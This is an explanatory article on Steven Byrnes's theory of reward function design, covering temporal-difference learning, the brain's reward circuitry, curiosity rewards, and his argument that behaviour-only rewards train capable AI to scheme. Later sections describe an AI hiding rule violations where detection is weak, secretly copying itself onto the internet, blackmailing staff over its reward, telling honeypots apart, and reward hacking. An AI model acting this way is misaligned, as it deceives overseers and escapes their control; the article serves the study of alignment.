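# Rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts, and human social instincts as an example

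## How rewards shape what an agent wants

Reinforcement learning is a method of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a high score. The score comes from a reward function, a fixed rule that produces a number as the agent acts. AlphaZero, a chess program from the company DeepMind, got +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned all its strategy from that rule. If the two signs were swapped, the same training would produce a program that is very good at losing. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the same idea in 1898, long before there were computers. His "law of effect" holds that animals repeat behaviour that has brought good results and avoid behaviour that has hurt them.

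In nearly all of this work, the reward depends on what the agent visibly does or on what happens in the world. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience at the Astera Institute, thinks the human brain is different. *Reward Function Design*, a forum post that collects his ideas on the subject, argues that the innate drives behind compassion, pride and norm-following produce rewards that depend partly on what a person is thinking. Most of the theory is his own, and he has published it on internet forums without peer review, but it starts from fairly ordinary reinforcement learning.

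### Four parts of an agent

These agents are "actor-critic" and "model-based". They have a reward function, a world model that predicts the results of an action, a planner (the "actor") that proposes courses of action, and a value function (the "critic") that estimates future reward. Experience improves all of these except the reward function, which stays as the programmer wrote it.

A robot that gets a reward for docking at a charger comes to a fork in a corridor. Its planner proposes turning left. The world model predicts that the left branch leads to the charger, and the value function assigns that outcome a value. The planner then proposes turning right, which gets a lower value, so the robot goes left. The reward function emits a signal only when the robot docks, and that signal corrects the value function for next time. The reward function therefore influenced the choice only through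 the value estimates that earlier rewards had shaped.

### The temporal-difference update

The commonest rule for correcting the value function is the temporal-difference update. When the agent moves from a state s to a next state s′ and receives a reward r, the estimate V(s) changes as follows:

V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error. It equals the reward the agent has just received, plus the reward it now expects later, minus the reward it had expected before the move. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count less than near ones. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

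Suppose α = 0.1, docking gives a reward of r = 1, and the run ends there, so V(s′) = 0. The estimated value of standing in front of the charger starts at 0. It rises to 0 + 0.1(1 − 0) = 0.1 after one docking, 0.1 + 0.1(1 − 0.1) = 0.19 after a second, and 0.19 + 0.1(1 − 0.19) = 0.271 after a third. Each docking closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so the estimate takes 22 dockings to pass 0.9.

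Value also spreads backwards to earlier positions. Let γ = 0.9, and consider the spot one step before the charger's doorstep, where the robot never receives any reward. On the first run, the doorstep still has a value of 0 when the robot reaches it, so the earlier spot stays at 0. On the second run, the doorstep has a value of 0.1, and the earlier spot rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. After the third run, the earlier spot is at 0.0252, and with enough runs it settles at 0.9. This is how an agent comes to want things that are not rewarding in themselves, such as being in the right corridor.

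The rule also works in reverse. If the charger breaks and docking gives no reward, the doorstep's value falls from 0.271 to 0.2439 on the next visit and keeps falling with further visits. A learned liking lasts only while rewards keep supporting it, or while the agent stays away and so doesn't learn that they have stopped.

Neuroscientists took up this equation because bursts of activity in dopamine neurons, which they can record, seem to track the prediction error. Nathaniel Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, counts this account among the most prominent and quantitatively successful theories of how brains choose actions. He also points out that the basic version involves no search, only the chaining together of reinforced steps, although planning looks like a search through possible routes. Model-based reinforcement learning is one proposal for adding that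 search.

### When value and reward come apart

Because the agent picks plans by their estimated value, it can act against its own reward function. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a person who refuses a highly addictive drug for fear of addiction. The drug would trigger a large reward, but the person has never had that reward and has a low opinion of a life of addiction.

The refusal can last because the person's estimate of the drug's value doesn't update while they abstain. Suppose the estimate is −5 and the actual reward would be +10. If someone forced the drug on them, with α = 0.1 and only the immediate reward counted, the estimate would rise to −3.5, then −2.15, then −0.935, and become positive with the fourth dose. Foresight protects the person's present values by keeping the person out of the situation that would change those values. Some people go further and take medication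 that changes the reward. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. Byrnes describes both as people editing their own reward function to agree with their value function.

It is less clear how far this applies to artificial agents. The drug is easy to avoid because the temptation is rare and a person can see it coming. An agent that explored everything, including cocaine, would end up addicted. If an agent's goal differs slightly from its reward in almost every episode, the agent cannot avoid the difference, and thousands of small corrections may pull the goal towards the reward.

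Refusing the drug is sensible for the person, but it would be a fault to a programmer who had written the reward function and was counting on it to determine behaviour. Byrnes uses it as his clearest case of goal misgeneralization, by which he means failures in which the learned value function departs from the reward function that trained it when the agent faces unfamiliar situations. One should expect such failures with clever plans, because often nobody has tried them before. The reward function will correct the value function's estimate once the plan is over, but that is too late if the plan was to copy the agent onto outside computers.

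Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when a fault in the reward function lets an agent get a high reward in a way the designer did not want. In the standard example, an agent playing the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* sought points and found that it scored more by circling to collect power-ups repeatedly than by finishing the race. The agent's values matched the reward function, but points were a poor measure of winning.

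Usage varies among researchers, and Byrnes warns that several of these terms have conflicting definitions.

### The brain as a reinforcement learner

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a version of this same design. His mapping, which he simplifies on purpose, goes roughly like this:

| Part of the agent | Proposed counterpart in the brain | Innate or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Hypothalamus and brainstem, the seat of innate drives | Innate |
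| Value function | Striatum and related areas | Learned |
| World model and planner | Cortex | Learned |

The innate drives include the obvious ones (pain is bad, eating when hungry is good) and, on his account, social ones. In his view, a hunger striker's wish to eat and wish for freedom both trace back to innate drives, and the cortex supplies the understanding that turns either into a plan. He rejects the common picture in which base urges come from the old parts of the brain and noble aims come from the cortex.

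The table is based on a distinction in Byrnes's post *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026). A brain area "learns from scratch" if its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime, like a neural network that starts from random weights. He proposes that the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and much of the amygdala work this way. He calls these areas, which make up over 90% of the human brain by volume, the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, where the genome specifies circuits that do their job from birth.

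The genome still specifies the cortex's learning rules and large-scale wiring, so the cortex isn't a blank slate. The innate part of the brain can also change with experience. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes an animal more aggressive the more fights it has won, though a circuit like that is more like a counter than a model of the world.

If the division is right, it raises a problem for evolution. A mouse's brainstem can contain a detector for dark shapes expanding overhead, connected directly to the circuit for running away. Nothing similar can work for debt or a friend's good opinion, because neurons come to represent those ideas only through learning, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so. Byrnes's answer involves short-term predictors, which are learned models that translate thoughts into signals an innate circuit can use.

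### What neuroscientists accept and dispute

The link between innate drives and deep brain structures is the least controversial part of the mapping. Experimenters have triggered thirst, itch and nausea in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells in these structures. The dopamine theory also has wide support, at least as an account of simple learning. Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch.

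Byrnes has several arguments that it does. He cites Morton and Johnson, who wrote in 1991 that newborns' movements seem to depend mainly on structures below the cortex. He admits that experiments on newborns are hard to interpret, and researchers have argued for decades over whether babies imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. He also points to the cerebellum, where about 50 billion granule cells mix incoming signals in what looks like a locally random way. A genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection, and whatever receives a random mixture of signals has to learn how to use it. He is most persuaded by the fact that he has assumed the hypothesis for years and keeps finding good explanations with it. That is a fair reason for him to keep using it, but it is weaker evidence for others, since he also judges which explanations are good.

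Byrnes says he isn't sure where the field stands, because few neuroscientists pose the question in this form. He counts Randall O'Reilly and others in the connectionist tradition, who model the mind with learning networks, as agreeing with him. He expects disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialized modules into the mind, and from cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum. Others compare evolution to pretraining, so that the cortex starts out with useful behaviour already in it. Byrnes himself first assigned the whole telencephalon, the large forward part of the brain, to the learning side, but in 2024 he removed the pallidum from that side.

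Some neuroscientists have since adopted the scheme. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) draw on recent atlases of the cell types in the whole mouse brain. Neurons are most varied in the hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring deep regions, while the much larger cortex and cerebellum repeat a modest set of types. Chen and Macosko take this as a sign of two designs. A general learning algorithm grows by adding copies of the same unit, but each special-purpose drive or reflex needs new parts. They describe the system of drives and reflexes as a biological reward function.

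The cell counts are solid data and fit the theory well, but they don't prove it. A region could need many cell types to regulate breathing and swallowing, whatever its role in reward, and the cortex could be uniform without being useless at birth. The paper is also a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and it isn't independent confirmation, because its acknowledgements thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents much the same division to general readers and compares the young cortex to an untrained network.

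Some also object to calling any of this reinforcement learning. The term suggests that reward comes from the environment, whereas a brain has to compute it from its own internal signals. It also suggests that animals maximize a discounted sum of future rewards, which is a strong claim. Byrnes replies that if the brain's algorithm appeared in a public code library, every AI researcher would classify it as reinforcement learning. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Under Thorndike's, the loosest, even a decapitated cockroach does reinforcement learning, since it can still learn from the consequences of its movements.

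A more substantial doubt is about how much rewards explain. Critics find it hard to see how training on innate rewards could produce the fear of death or parents' hopes for their children. Byrnes grants that the reward function isn't the only influence on what people end up wanting, but he thinks it has an outsized one, which he calls a conjecture.

### Brain-like AGI

Most of Byrnes's arguments concern brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), which doesn't exist yet. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do things like invent technologies and carry out complex projects. Brain-like AGI would do these things with algorithms similar to the human brain's, which he thinks are some yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning.

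A language model trained mainly by prediction gets its abilities differently. It learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing, and in the process picks up human knowledge and habits of expression. Developers then adjust the model with reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Chen and Macosko contrast this late adjustment with evolution, which gave animals an elaborate set of drives that guide their learning. If the reward were always zero, a language model would still come out of its prediction training able to write like a person, but an agent that learned to act from reward alone would have no reason to prefer one action to another, however long it trained. Brain-like AGI would also keep learning as it ran, so its values could keep changing after its developers released it.

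The line between the two is blurry, since developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models more capable. Byrnes extends his central argument to future language models, provided their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than prediction.

The builders of a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function, and they could leave out anything like human social drives. Byrnes doubts that intelligence requires such drives. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, reason and answer questions about ethics correctly, but are not motivated by the answers.

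## What makes a reward depend on behaviour or on thought

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Steven Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's externally visible behaviour and the state of the world. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Rewards for winning at chess, beating a video game or balancing a pole are all behaviorist by this definition, and Byrnes thinks almost every reward function in the research literature is too. He cares about the difference because he believes behaviorist rewards would teach a capable AI to hide its misconduct.

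According to Byrnes, people often get rewards that depend on thought. He gives an example in *Reward Function Design*. Suppose somebody important said something confusing to you an hour ago, and you have only now realised that it was a compliment. You feel a rush of pleasure although nothing in the room has changed and you haven't moved, so in humans a thought alone can set off a reward.

The term "behaviorist reward" comes from behaviorism, a school of psychology influential in the first half of the twentieth century. Byrnes describes the school, admittedly as a caricature, as rejecting all talk of thoughts and feelings and studying only what an animal visibly does. This fits John B. Watson, who launched behaviorism in 1913, better than B. F. Skinner, its best-known later figure. Skinner accepted that people have thoughts, but he counted thinking as a kind of behaviour that only the person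 doing it can observe. Byrnes's term is narrower than either man's doctrine because it describes only what a reward depends on, not whether the agent thinks. For example, a chess program with a behaviorist reward may still search twenty moves ahead.

### A test with two agents

Byrnes gives no formula, but the usual notation makes one easy to write. Researchers commonly describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for how actions change the state. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, give the standard form of its reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. A behaviorist reward has this form, while a non-behaviorist reward needs one more input:

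Behaviorist: R(s, a, s′)

Non-behaviorist: R(s, a, s′, h)

Here h stands for the agent's internal state, including its memories, predictions and the plan it is considering. The reward is non-behaviorist only if changing h can change the reward while everything else stays the same.

In standard theory, the reward does not depend on h, as Byrnes points out in *The technical alignment problem* (last revised January 2026). Even in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, where the agent sees only part of the state and has to guess the rest, the reward depends on the true state and not on the guess. For example, a poker program with the better cards wins the pot at the showdown, whatever it believed about its opponent's hand. Some researchers have extended the framework to let the reward depend on the guess, for tasks in which the aim is to become certain of something, but this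 is a specialist variant.

A reward function is non-behaviorist if it could give different rewards to two agents that have lived in identical worlds, made the same observations and taken the same actions, and differ only in what has gone on inside them. Their whole pasts have to match, not only the latest step, because a reward can depend on history without depending on thought. For example, a café that gives a free coffee on every tenth visit only has to count a customer's visits, whatever the reasons for them.

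Consider again the robot that gets a reward of 1 for docking at its charger. Suppose there are two, and a lamp hangs above the charger. One heads for the charger and the other for the light, but both dock and get 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and estimates that start at 0, the first robot's estimate of the charger's value and the second robot's estimate of the light's value both rise to 0.1. A behaviorist reward must be the same for both robots until their behaviour differs, for instance when someone moves the lamp. The light-seeking robot would then follow the lamp, get no reward, and begin to value the light less.

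A non-behaviorist reward could distinguish between the robots on the first run by giving a reward of 1 only if the robot docks and its plan contains the charger. The designer would then need a way to detect whether the plan contains the charger, which is difficult if the robot has learned its own way of representing chargers.

A reward is non-behaviorist only if the agent's thoughts affect the reward itself, which is the r in the temporal-difference update. This differs from the value function, which in a sense evaluates thoughts whenever the agent considers a plan. The value function's estimates only carry forward what the agent learned from earlier rewards and provide no new evidence about what is good.

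### Cases near the border

A game score is a simple example of a reward that depends only on behaviour. Two players who make the same moves in the same game get the same points, even if one has a deep strategy and the other is pressing buttons at random.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The reward model scores the chatbot's text, and Byrnes counts this as behaviorist because the text is the chatbot's behaviour. The reward model may have learned to give low scores to answers that sound insincere, but it will still give the same score to two chatbots that write the same answer, even if one of them internally represents the answer as false. Using a human judge instead would still make the reward behaviorist, because judges think about motives but have to infer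 them from what they can see.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have a grader score the reasoning too. By the standard Byrnes applies to answers, this rewards behaviour, because the reasoning is also text that the model produces. Two models could write the same reasoning through different internal computations, and the grader would give them the same score. Someone who counts only the final answer as behaviour would call this a reward for thought. Byrnes's standard seems more useful here, because a model can learn to write reasoning that scores well, just as it can with answers.

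A reward is clearly non-behaviorist if it comes from a classifier on a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. A developer could train a classifier to detect whether the activations represent a statement as false, and use its output as a reward. Two models that write the same sentence could then get different rewards. Interpretability tools work out what a network's internal states represent, and in *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of one that examines an agent's planner and directly influences the agent's reward. Researchers have begun to experiment with rewards like these. Byrnes expects many such plans to fail but considers some promising.

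A reward can depend on something inside the agent, such as hunger, without depending on its thoughts. In a simulation by Booth and colleagues, an agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it ate on the step before. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step, and it cannot eat while it is thirsty. Its task is to be hungry on as few of 200 steps as possible, so the reward is 1 whenever it isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Hunger is part of the state s, along with thirst and the agent's position. Two agents that had eaten at the same times would be equally hungry, whatever they were thinking, so the reward is behaviorist.

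Roughly the same reasoning applies to animals. A vet can measure blood sugar and the fullness of a stomach without knowing what the animal is thinking. "The state of the world" therefore has to include the agent's body, and the two agents in the test need bodies in the same condition. Real bodies complicate this more than the simulated one does, because thinking about dinner can make a person salivate. But a thought that affects the reward only through the stomach doesn't make the reward non-behaviorist, because two people with the same stomach contents and blood sugar would still get the same reward.

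The entropy bonus is a stranger case. Many reinforcement learning programs include it to stop an agent from settling too early on one action. It measures how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities π over the available actions:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

A robot that gives each branch of a fork a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, while one that goes left with a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06. Even if both robots go left, the first would get a bonus about twelve times as large. Under the formal test, this bonus is a non-behaviorist reward. So is a penalty that developers commonly add in RLHF, which grows as a chatbot's probabilities drift away from those of the original model, so even ordinary chatbot training is not purely behaviorist by this test.

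The formula seems broader here than what Byrnes has in mind. The entropy bonus depends on how undecided the robot is, but not on what it is thinking about. An observer could also estimate the robot's probabilities by watching it at the same fork a few hundred times, which would not work for a private belief that never affects its choices.

### Curiosity and novelty

Byrnes's example of a non-behaviorist reward in mainstream machine learning is curiosity, which addresses a problem that the game *Montezuma's Revenge* made famous. The player has to climb ladders and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points, and an agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets there. If every reward is 0 and every estimate starts at 0, the prediction error is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0, so learning never begins. In 2015, a program that had learned to play dozens of Atari games scored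 no points in this one. Brian Christian describes the problem in the interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*.

A curiosity reward gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. In the commonest version, the agent's world model predicts the next observation, and the agent gets a bonus that grows with the size of its mistake:

r = r(game) + β × (predicted observation − actual observation)²

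The factor β sets the weight of the curiosity bonus. Suppose β = 0.1, and a robot opens a door expecting a dark room (0) but finds a bright one (1). It gets a bonus of 0.1. After several visits it predicts 0.9, and the bonus falls to 0.001. The robot now has more to gain from rooms it can't yet predict. A second robot that had expected a bright room from the start would have got almost no bonus for opening the same door. Even robots with the same past can get different rewards, because they may have learned different world models from it.

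Novelty rewards are closely related. The simplest kind adds β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth of what the first did. Dyna-Q+, a program in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, instead adds κ√τ, where κ is a constant and τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried an action in a given state. With κ = 0.01, an action untried for 100 steps earns a bonus of 0.1, and one untried for 10,000 steps earns 1. Booth and colleagues point out that this bonus goes against the textbook's own advice that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how.

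Byrnes treats "curiosity" and "novelty" rewards as one category, but the two-agents test separates them. Someone with a notebook and a clock could compute a visit count or a waiting time without knowing anything about the agent's thoughts, as the café does with its customers. A novelty reward becomes non-behaviorist only when the agent's learning affects which states count as familiar. This dependence on learning is hard to avoid in a video game because exactly the same screen may never appear twice.

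Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI built a reward of this kind in 2018. One network, with fixed random weights, turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions are accurate for screens like those it has often seen, so a large error means the screen is new. The agent averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same learning algorithm without this reward averaged 2,497, and an average human player scores 4,753.

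Rewards for surprise have a well-known fault called the "noisy TV" problem. If the robot finds a television that shows a black screen (0) or a white one (1) at random, the best it can do is predict 0.5 every time, so its squared error stays at 0.25 however long it watches. With β = 0.1, each new picture brings a bonus of 0.025, so the robot earns as much from 40 pictures as from docking and has no reason to leave.

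Burda and colleagues saw something similar in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They rewarded an agent for errors in predicting the next screen, and set the game to repeat the previous button press at random from time to time. The agent averaged only 400 points and tended to go back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary between them, it couldn't predict which room it would see next because of the random repeats. Its reward depended on its own predictions, so it kept being rewarded for its errors there.

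A possible remedy is to reward the agent for getting better at prediction instead of for prediction error. Jürgen Schmidhuber's version, "compression progress", measures how much better the agent has become at summarising its observations. *Part VII — The Frontier*, an anonymous course text, explains that this bonus is zero for random noise, because nobody can get better at predicting it. The bonus is also low in familiar places and highest where the agent is learning fastest.

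Even a curiosity reward without this fault would be a poor basis for good motives. Byrnes still expects AGI to need one at first. In *Two subsystems*, an earlier post in his series on brain-like AGI, he argues that a system that starts out knowing nothing needs a push towards information, but could later do without the reward. An AGI that wanted to invent a better solar cell would look for information because it would help with the invention, just as a person may read a boring manual to get a job done.

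The AGI might go on satisfying its curiosity at the expense of things people care about more. Byrnes imagines one so interested in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more of them. He thinks developers could probably turn curiosity off in time, but they might have to find the right moment by trial and error, with systems that could be trying to deceive them.

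A curiosity reward also doesn't direct an agent towards people. A curious agent might study the shapes of clouds for ever, or run Rule 110 in its head, which is a simple procedure for updating a row of cells. Rule 110 generates endlessly complicated patterns, and an agent absorbed in them would collect rewards for thought alone while ignoring the physical world. Byrnes suggests that AGI would need a further drive to pay attention to humans, language or technology.

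Elon Musk is more hopeful about curiosity. He proposed that his company xAI build an AI that is as curious as possible, arguing that it would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, likes the sentiment but argues that such an AI need not value what people value. He seems right, at least about curiosity as the formulas above define it, because a bonus for prediction error depends on how surprising an outcome is and not on whether it is good or bad.

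Byrnes agrees that depending on thought isn't enough. In the comments on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a reader asked whether his argument about concealment applies to any imperfect reward, even one that depends on thoughts. He partly agreed, and said that it does apply to curiosity. He is hopeful only about particular non-behaviorist rewards, especially ones like human social drives.

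### Where the agent ends

The formula R(s, a, s′, h) assumes a boundary between the agent and the world, and whoever builds the model chooses where to put it. If they define a larger state that contains both s and h, the reward is again a function of a state, an action and the next state, and no reward is non-behaviorist. Researchers already move the boundary when it suits them. The grid world treats the agent's hunger as part of its environment, and textbooks often treat a robot's motors the same way.

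A reward that depends on an agent's thoughts can validly be redescribed as one that depends on the state, if the state includes the agent's world model and plans. But the rules for how actions change the state then change whenever the agent learns. A Markov decision process normally has fixed rules, so standard proofs that learning will settle on a good policy no longer apply. Moving the learning algorithm into the environment as well restores fixed rules, but the environment then contains everything that made the choices, leaving no agent to reward.

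Redrawing the boundary between agent and environment also leaves the machine unchanged. An engineer may call a network's activations part of the environment, but disconnecting the classifier from them would still change the reward. A chess program has no such connection, because its planner affects the reward only through the moves it makes. The distinction can therefore be stated more concretely as whether information gets from the learned parts of an agent to its reward function by any route other than the agent's actions and their effects. Byrnes proposes such a route in the brain, in which short-term predictors carry signals from a person's thoughts to innate circuits. This is a claim about the brain's wiring, so it could turn out to be false.

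One still has to say which internal states count as thoughts. The entropy bonus depends on the agent's action probabilities but not on its beliefs. Curiosity depends on how accurate the agent's predictions are, whatever they are about. If Byrnes is right about compassion and pride, the rewards behind them depend on what a thought is about, which is much harder for a reward function to detect. The term "non-behaviorist" covers all of these rewards, so it is little help on its own in predicting how an agent will turn out.

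Rewards of this more demanding kind also blur the line between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. As Byrnes uses the terms, specification gaming means that the reward function scored some behaviour wrongly, and goal misgeneralization means that the agent learned the wrong lesson from its rewards. Suppose a classifier on activations mistakes planning a theft for planning a shopping trip, and the agent gets a reward before it has done anything. The reward function can't have scored any behaviour wrongly, because there hasn't been any. The classifier is a learned model and part of the reward function, so its mistake is both a failure of learning and a faulty reward.

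## The argument that behaviour-only rewards teach concealment

Steven Byrnes thinks behaviorist rewards would eventually turn a capable AI into a schemer, which he defines as an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do something very harmful. An AI that behaves well all its life because it never finds such a chance is still a schemer by this definition.

His argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* goes roughly like this:

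1. A behaviorist reward depends only on what is visible, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for detected lies.
2. No overseer detects every violation, especially in borderline cases.
3. An undetected violation keeps whatever reward it brings in. If a chatbot invents a source and the rater doesn't check, it gets the same rating as a chatbot that found a real one.
4. A capable agent learns to predict which violations the overseer will detect.
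5. What the agent learns from small violations generalizes, until it would like to escape oversight altogether.

For the last and boldest step, Byrnes usually gives the example of an AI in a laboratory that wants to copy itself secretly onto the internet. The copy could gather money and power, which help with almost any aim. If training had made the AI want to write great scientific papers, the copy could run extra experiments or hire ghostwriters. If the AI wanted reward itself, the copy could blackmail the staff into setting the reward to its maximum. Byrnes admits that this argument isn't conclusive. Even if a strategy would work, a given training run may never find it, because reinforcement learning rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment.

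### How much detection is enough

A small model makes the first four steps more precise. Suppose that breaking a rule earns 1 if nobody notices and costs L if the overseer catches it, which happens with probability p. Obeying the rule earns 0. The average reward for a violation is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − p(1 + L)

This is positive whenever p is below 1/(1 + L). With a penalty of 10, violations yield a net gain on average if the overseer catches fewer than about 9% of them. With a penalty of 100, the threshold falls to about 1%. Heavier penalties lower it further, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

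Mistaken accusations make heavy penalties even less useful. If the overseer wrongly penalises a fraction f of honest acts, honesty earns −fL on average, and breaking the rule is the better choice when p is below (1 + fL)/(1 + L). With f = 1% and L = 100, this threshold is about 2%, compared with 1% without mistakes. The threshold stays above f however large the penalty is.

In the model, imperfect detection can also deter violations. If an overseer catches 20% of violations and imposes a penalty of 10, the average violation is worth −1.2, so an agent that treated all violations alike would learn to avoid them.

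But the 20% detection rate may be an average over different situations. Suppose the rule concerns files, and the overseer catches 39% of violations in half the files and 1% in the rest. A violation is then worth −3.29 on average in the first half and 0.89 in the second. An agent that can tell the files apart learns to break the rule only where it is unlikely to be caught.

Raising the penalty to 100 would just about deter it, because violations in the poorly guarded files would be worth −0.01. If the agent then found a few files where the overseer catches only 0.5% of violations, violations there would be worth 0.495. The argument therefore works only if detection falls below the threshold in some situations and the agent recognises them. Byrnes thinks such situations cannot all be eliminated. That is plausible for an AI that does varied work in the real world, and less so for one with a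 narrow job and a thorough auditor.

### Wanting to escape and being able to

Byrnes is only making a claim about what the AI would want, and he doesn't argue that it would ever feel sure enough of success to act on it. In the comments he compares the AI to a small boy who gets a thrill from climbing trees and says he would like to go to outer space. It is easy to keep the boy out of space, but to keep him from wanting to go, someone would have to follow him around all day and make sure he never enjoyed being high up. Similarly, a few rewards for trivial undetected violations might be enough to make an AI like the idea of a much larger one.

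An agent with a world model can estimate the value of each outcome separately, then weigh the outcomes by their probabilities. Suppose it values an unnoticed violation at about 1 and a detected one at −10. If the chance of detection is 20%, the agent obeys, because breaking the rule has an expected value of −1.2. But a violation that was certain to go unnoticed would still be worth 1. Better detection therefore changes how often the agent breaks the rule, but may have little effect on what it would do if the overseer disappeared.

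### Adding a cost for the thought of harm

Suppose now that the agent also loses an amount h whenever it thinks of the harm a violation would do. If it cannot commit the violation without thinking of the harm, the average reward becomes

1 − p(1 + L) − h

and the threshold falls to (1 − h)/(1 + L). With L = 10 and h = 0.5, this is about 4.5%. If h is greater than 1, the violation loses on average even when the agent is certain that nobody will notice. The penalty L deters only in proportion to the chance of detection, but the agent pays h whether or not anyone is watching. It also pays while it is still considering the plan, before there is any behaviour to detect.

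A penalty of h = 1 that outweighs a small temptation may not outweigh a large one. If an unnoticed violation earned 2, the threshold with L = 10 would be back at about 8%. The penalty h would also apply to an honest agent that thinks about harm in order to prevent it, as a safety inspector has to. And the agent might learn to avoid the thought, or to disguise it from whatever detects it. Byrnes considers the main weakness of his post to be that he didn't work out exactly how the argument fails for non-behaviorist rewards.

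### Staged tests, simple rules and cautious rewards

Developers could stage fake opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, and penalise the AI when it takes one. Byrnes favours honeypots as a check. An AI that can't tell real opportunities from fake ones may leave both alone, although he expects very powerful AIs to be able to tell. He doubts that the penalties would remove the desire to misbehave. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave. If a riot killed the guards and a bus were waiting at the open gate to take everyone abroad, he would get on it. His punishments taught him which attempts fail. Byrnes says that, similarly, a bad scone puts him off that scone but not off good scones.

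The analogy is convincing about how an agent's beliefs can change while its desires stay the same, but less convincing about where the desires come from. The prisoner wanted freedom before his first attempt, and nothing in prison removes the drives behind that wish. An AI would have to acquire its wish to escape during training. If it had failed at everything resembling an escape from the start, it might never come to value escaping. To explain the wish, Byrnes has to rely on smaller violations that the AI did get away with.

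Byrnes also doubts that a preference for simple rules would prevent concealment, although "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". He thinks this preference can decide between rules that fit the evidence equally well, but can't outweigh evidence. He points out that MuZero, a game-playing program, can learn that the ghosts in *Pac-Man* are dangerous except when they turn blue. In the example with the files, a single estimate of −1.2 for all violations would be wrong by 2.09 for both kinds of file, and the prediction errors would push the agent towards two separate estimates.

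That happens only if the agent keeps breaking the rule in both kinds of file. An agent that obeyed from the beginning would never see the evidence. Byrnes says an AI can learn to want to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them. This seems more plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge than for a language model trained on millions of pages about rules.

Byrnes argues that using a trained classifier as the judge doesn't help much, because an AI that can fool people can also fool a classifier trained on their labels. He thinks penalising anything unlike the classifier's training examples would also penalise original ideas. One commenter proposed a subtler penalty, in which the reward function estimates its own uncertainty and subtracts, say, five standard deviations from its estimated reward. A plan with an estimated reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would score −5.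 If a safe experiment cut the standard deviation to 1, the same plan would score 5. This could work well for plans that look strange, but a well-hidden violation looks ordinary, so the reward function may assign it little or no uncertainty.

### Short horizons and better overseers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made some of the most effective objections in the comments, and Byrnes revised parts of his post in response.

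One was that developers reward an agent for what it did within some limited period, which Shah calls T. A copy on the internet that takes a year to become useful earns no reward for an agent whose tasks last an hour, so training gives the agent no reason to want one. Developers can also deliberately shorten this period. In a method called Myopic Optimization from Non-myopic Approval (MONA), an overseer scores each step by how good it seems for the long run, and the agent gets no credit for what the step later leads to.

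Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make an AI less capable. He also worries that an agent might acquire long-term desires by accident. Shah replied that this worry supports "this might happen", not "this is doomed", and Byrnes agreed and moved the point to a footnote. He conceded less about brain-like AGI, because he thinks no T connects how far ahead a person plans to how that person learned. His ten-year-old son, for example, has a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected T to grow to a year or more anyway, because many of the most valuable tasks take that long.

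The other disagreement was about overseers. Paul Christiano, a longtime AI alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter along with the agent. Byrnes first replied that AI assistants would miss some violations and would end up scheming themselves. Shah pointed out that the assistants only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He also objected that Byrnes assumed the hostile AI would be flawless but the helpful ones would be flawed. To address the worry about scheming, he said one could start with a trustworthy human and have each generation of AI help oversee the next.

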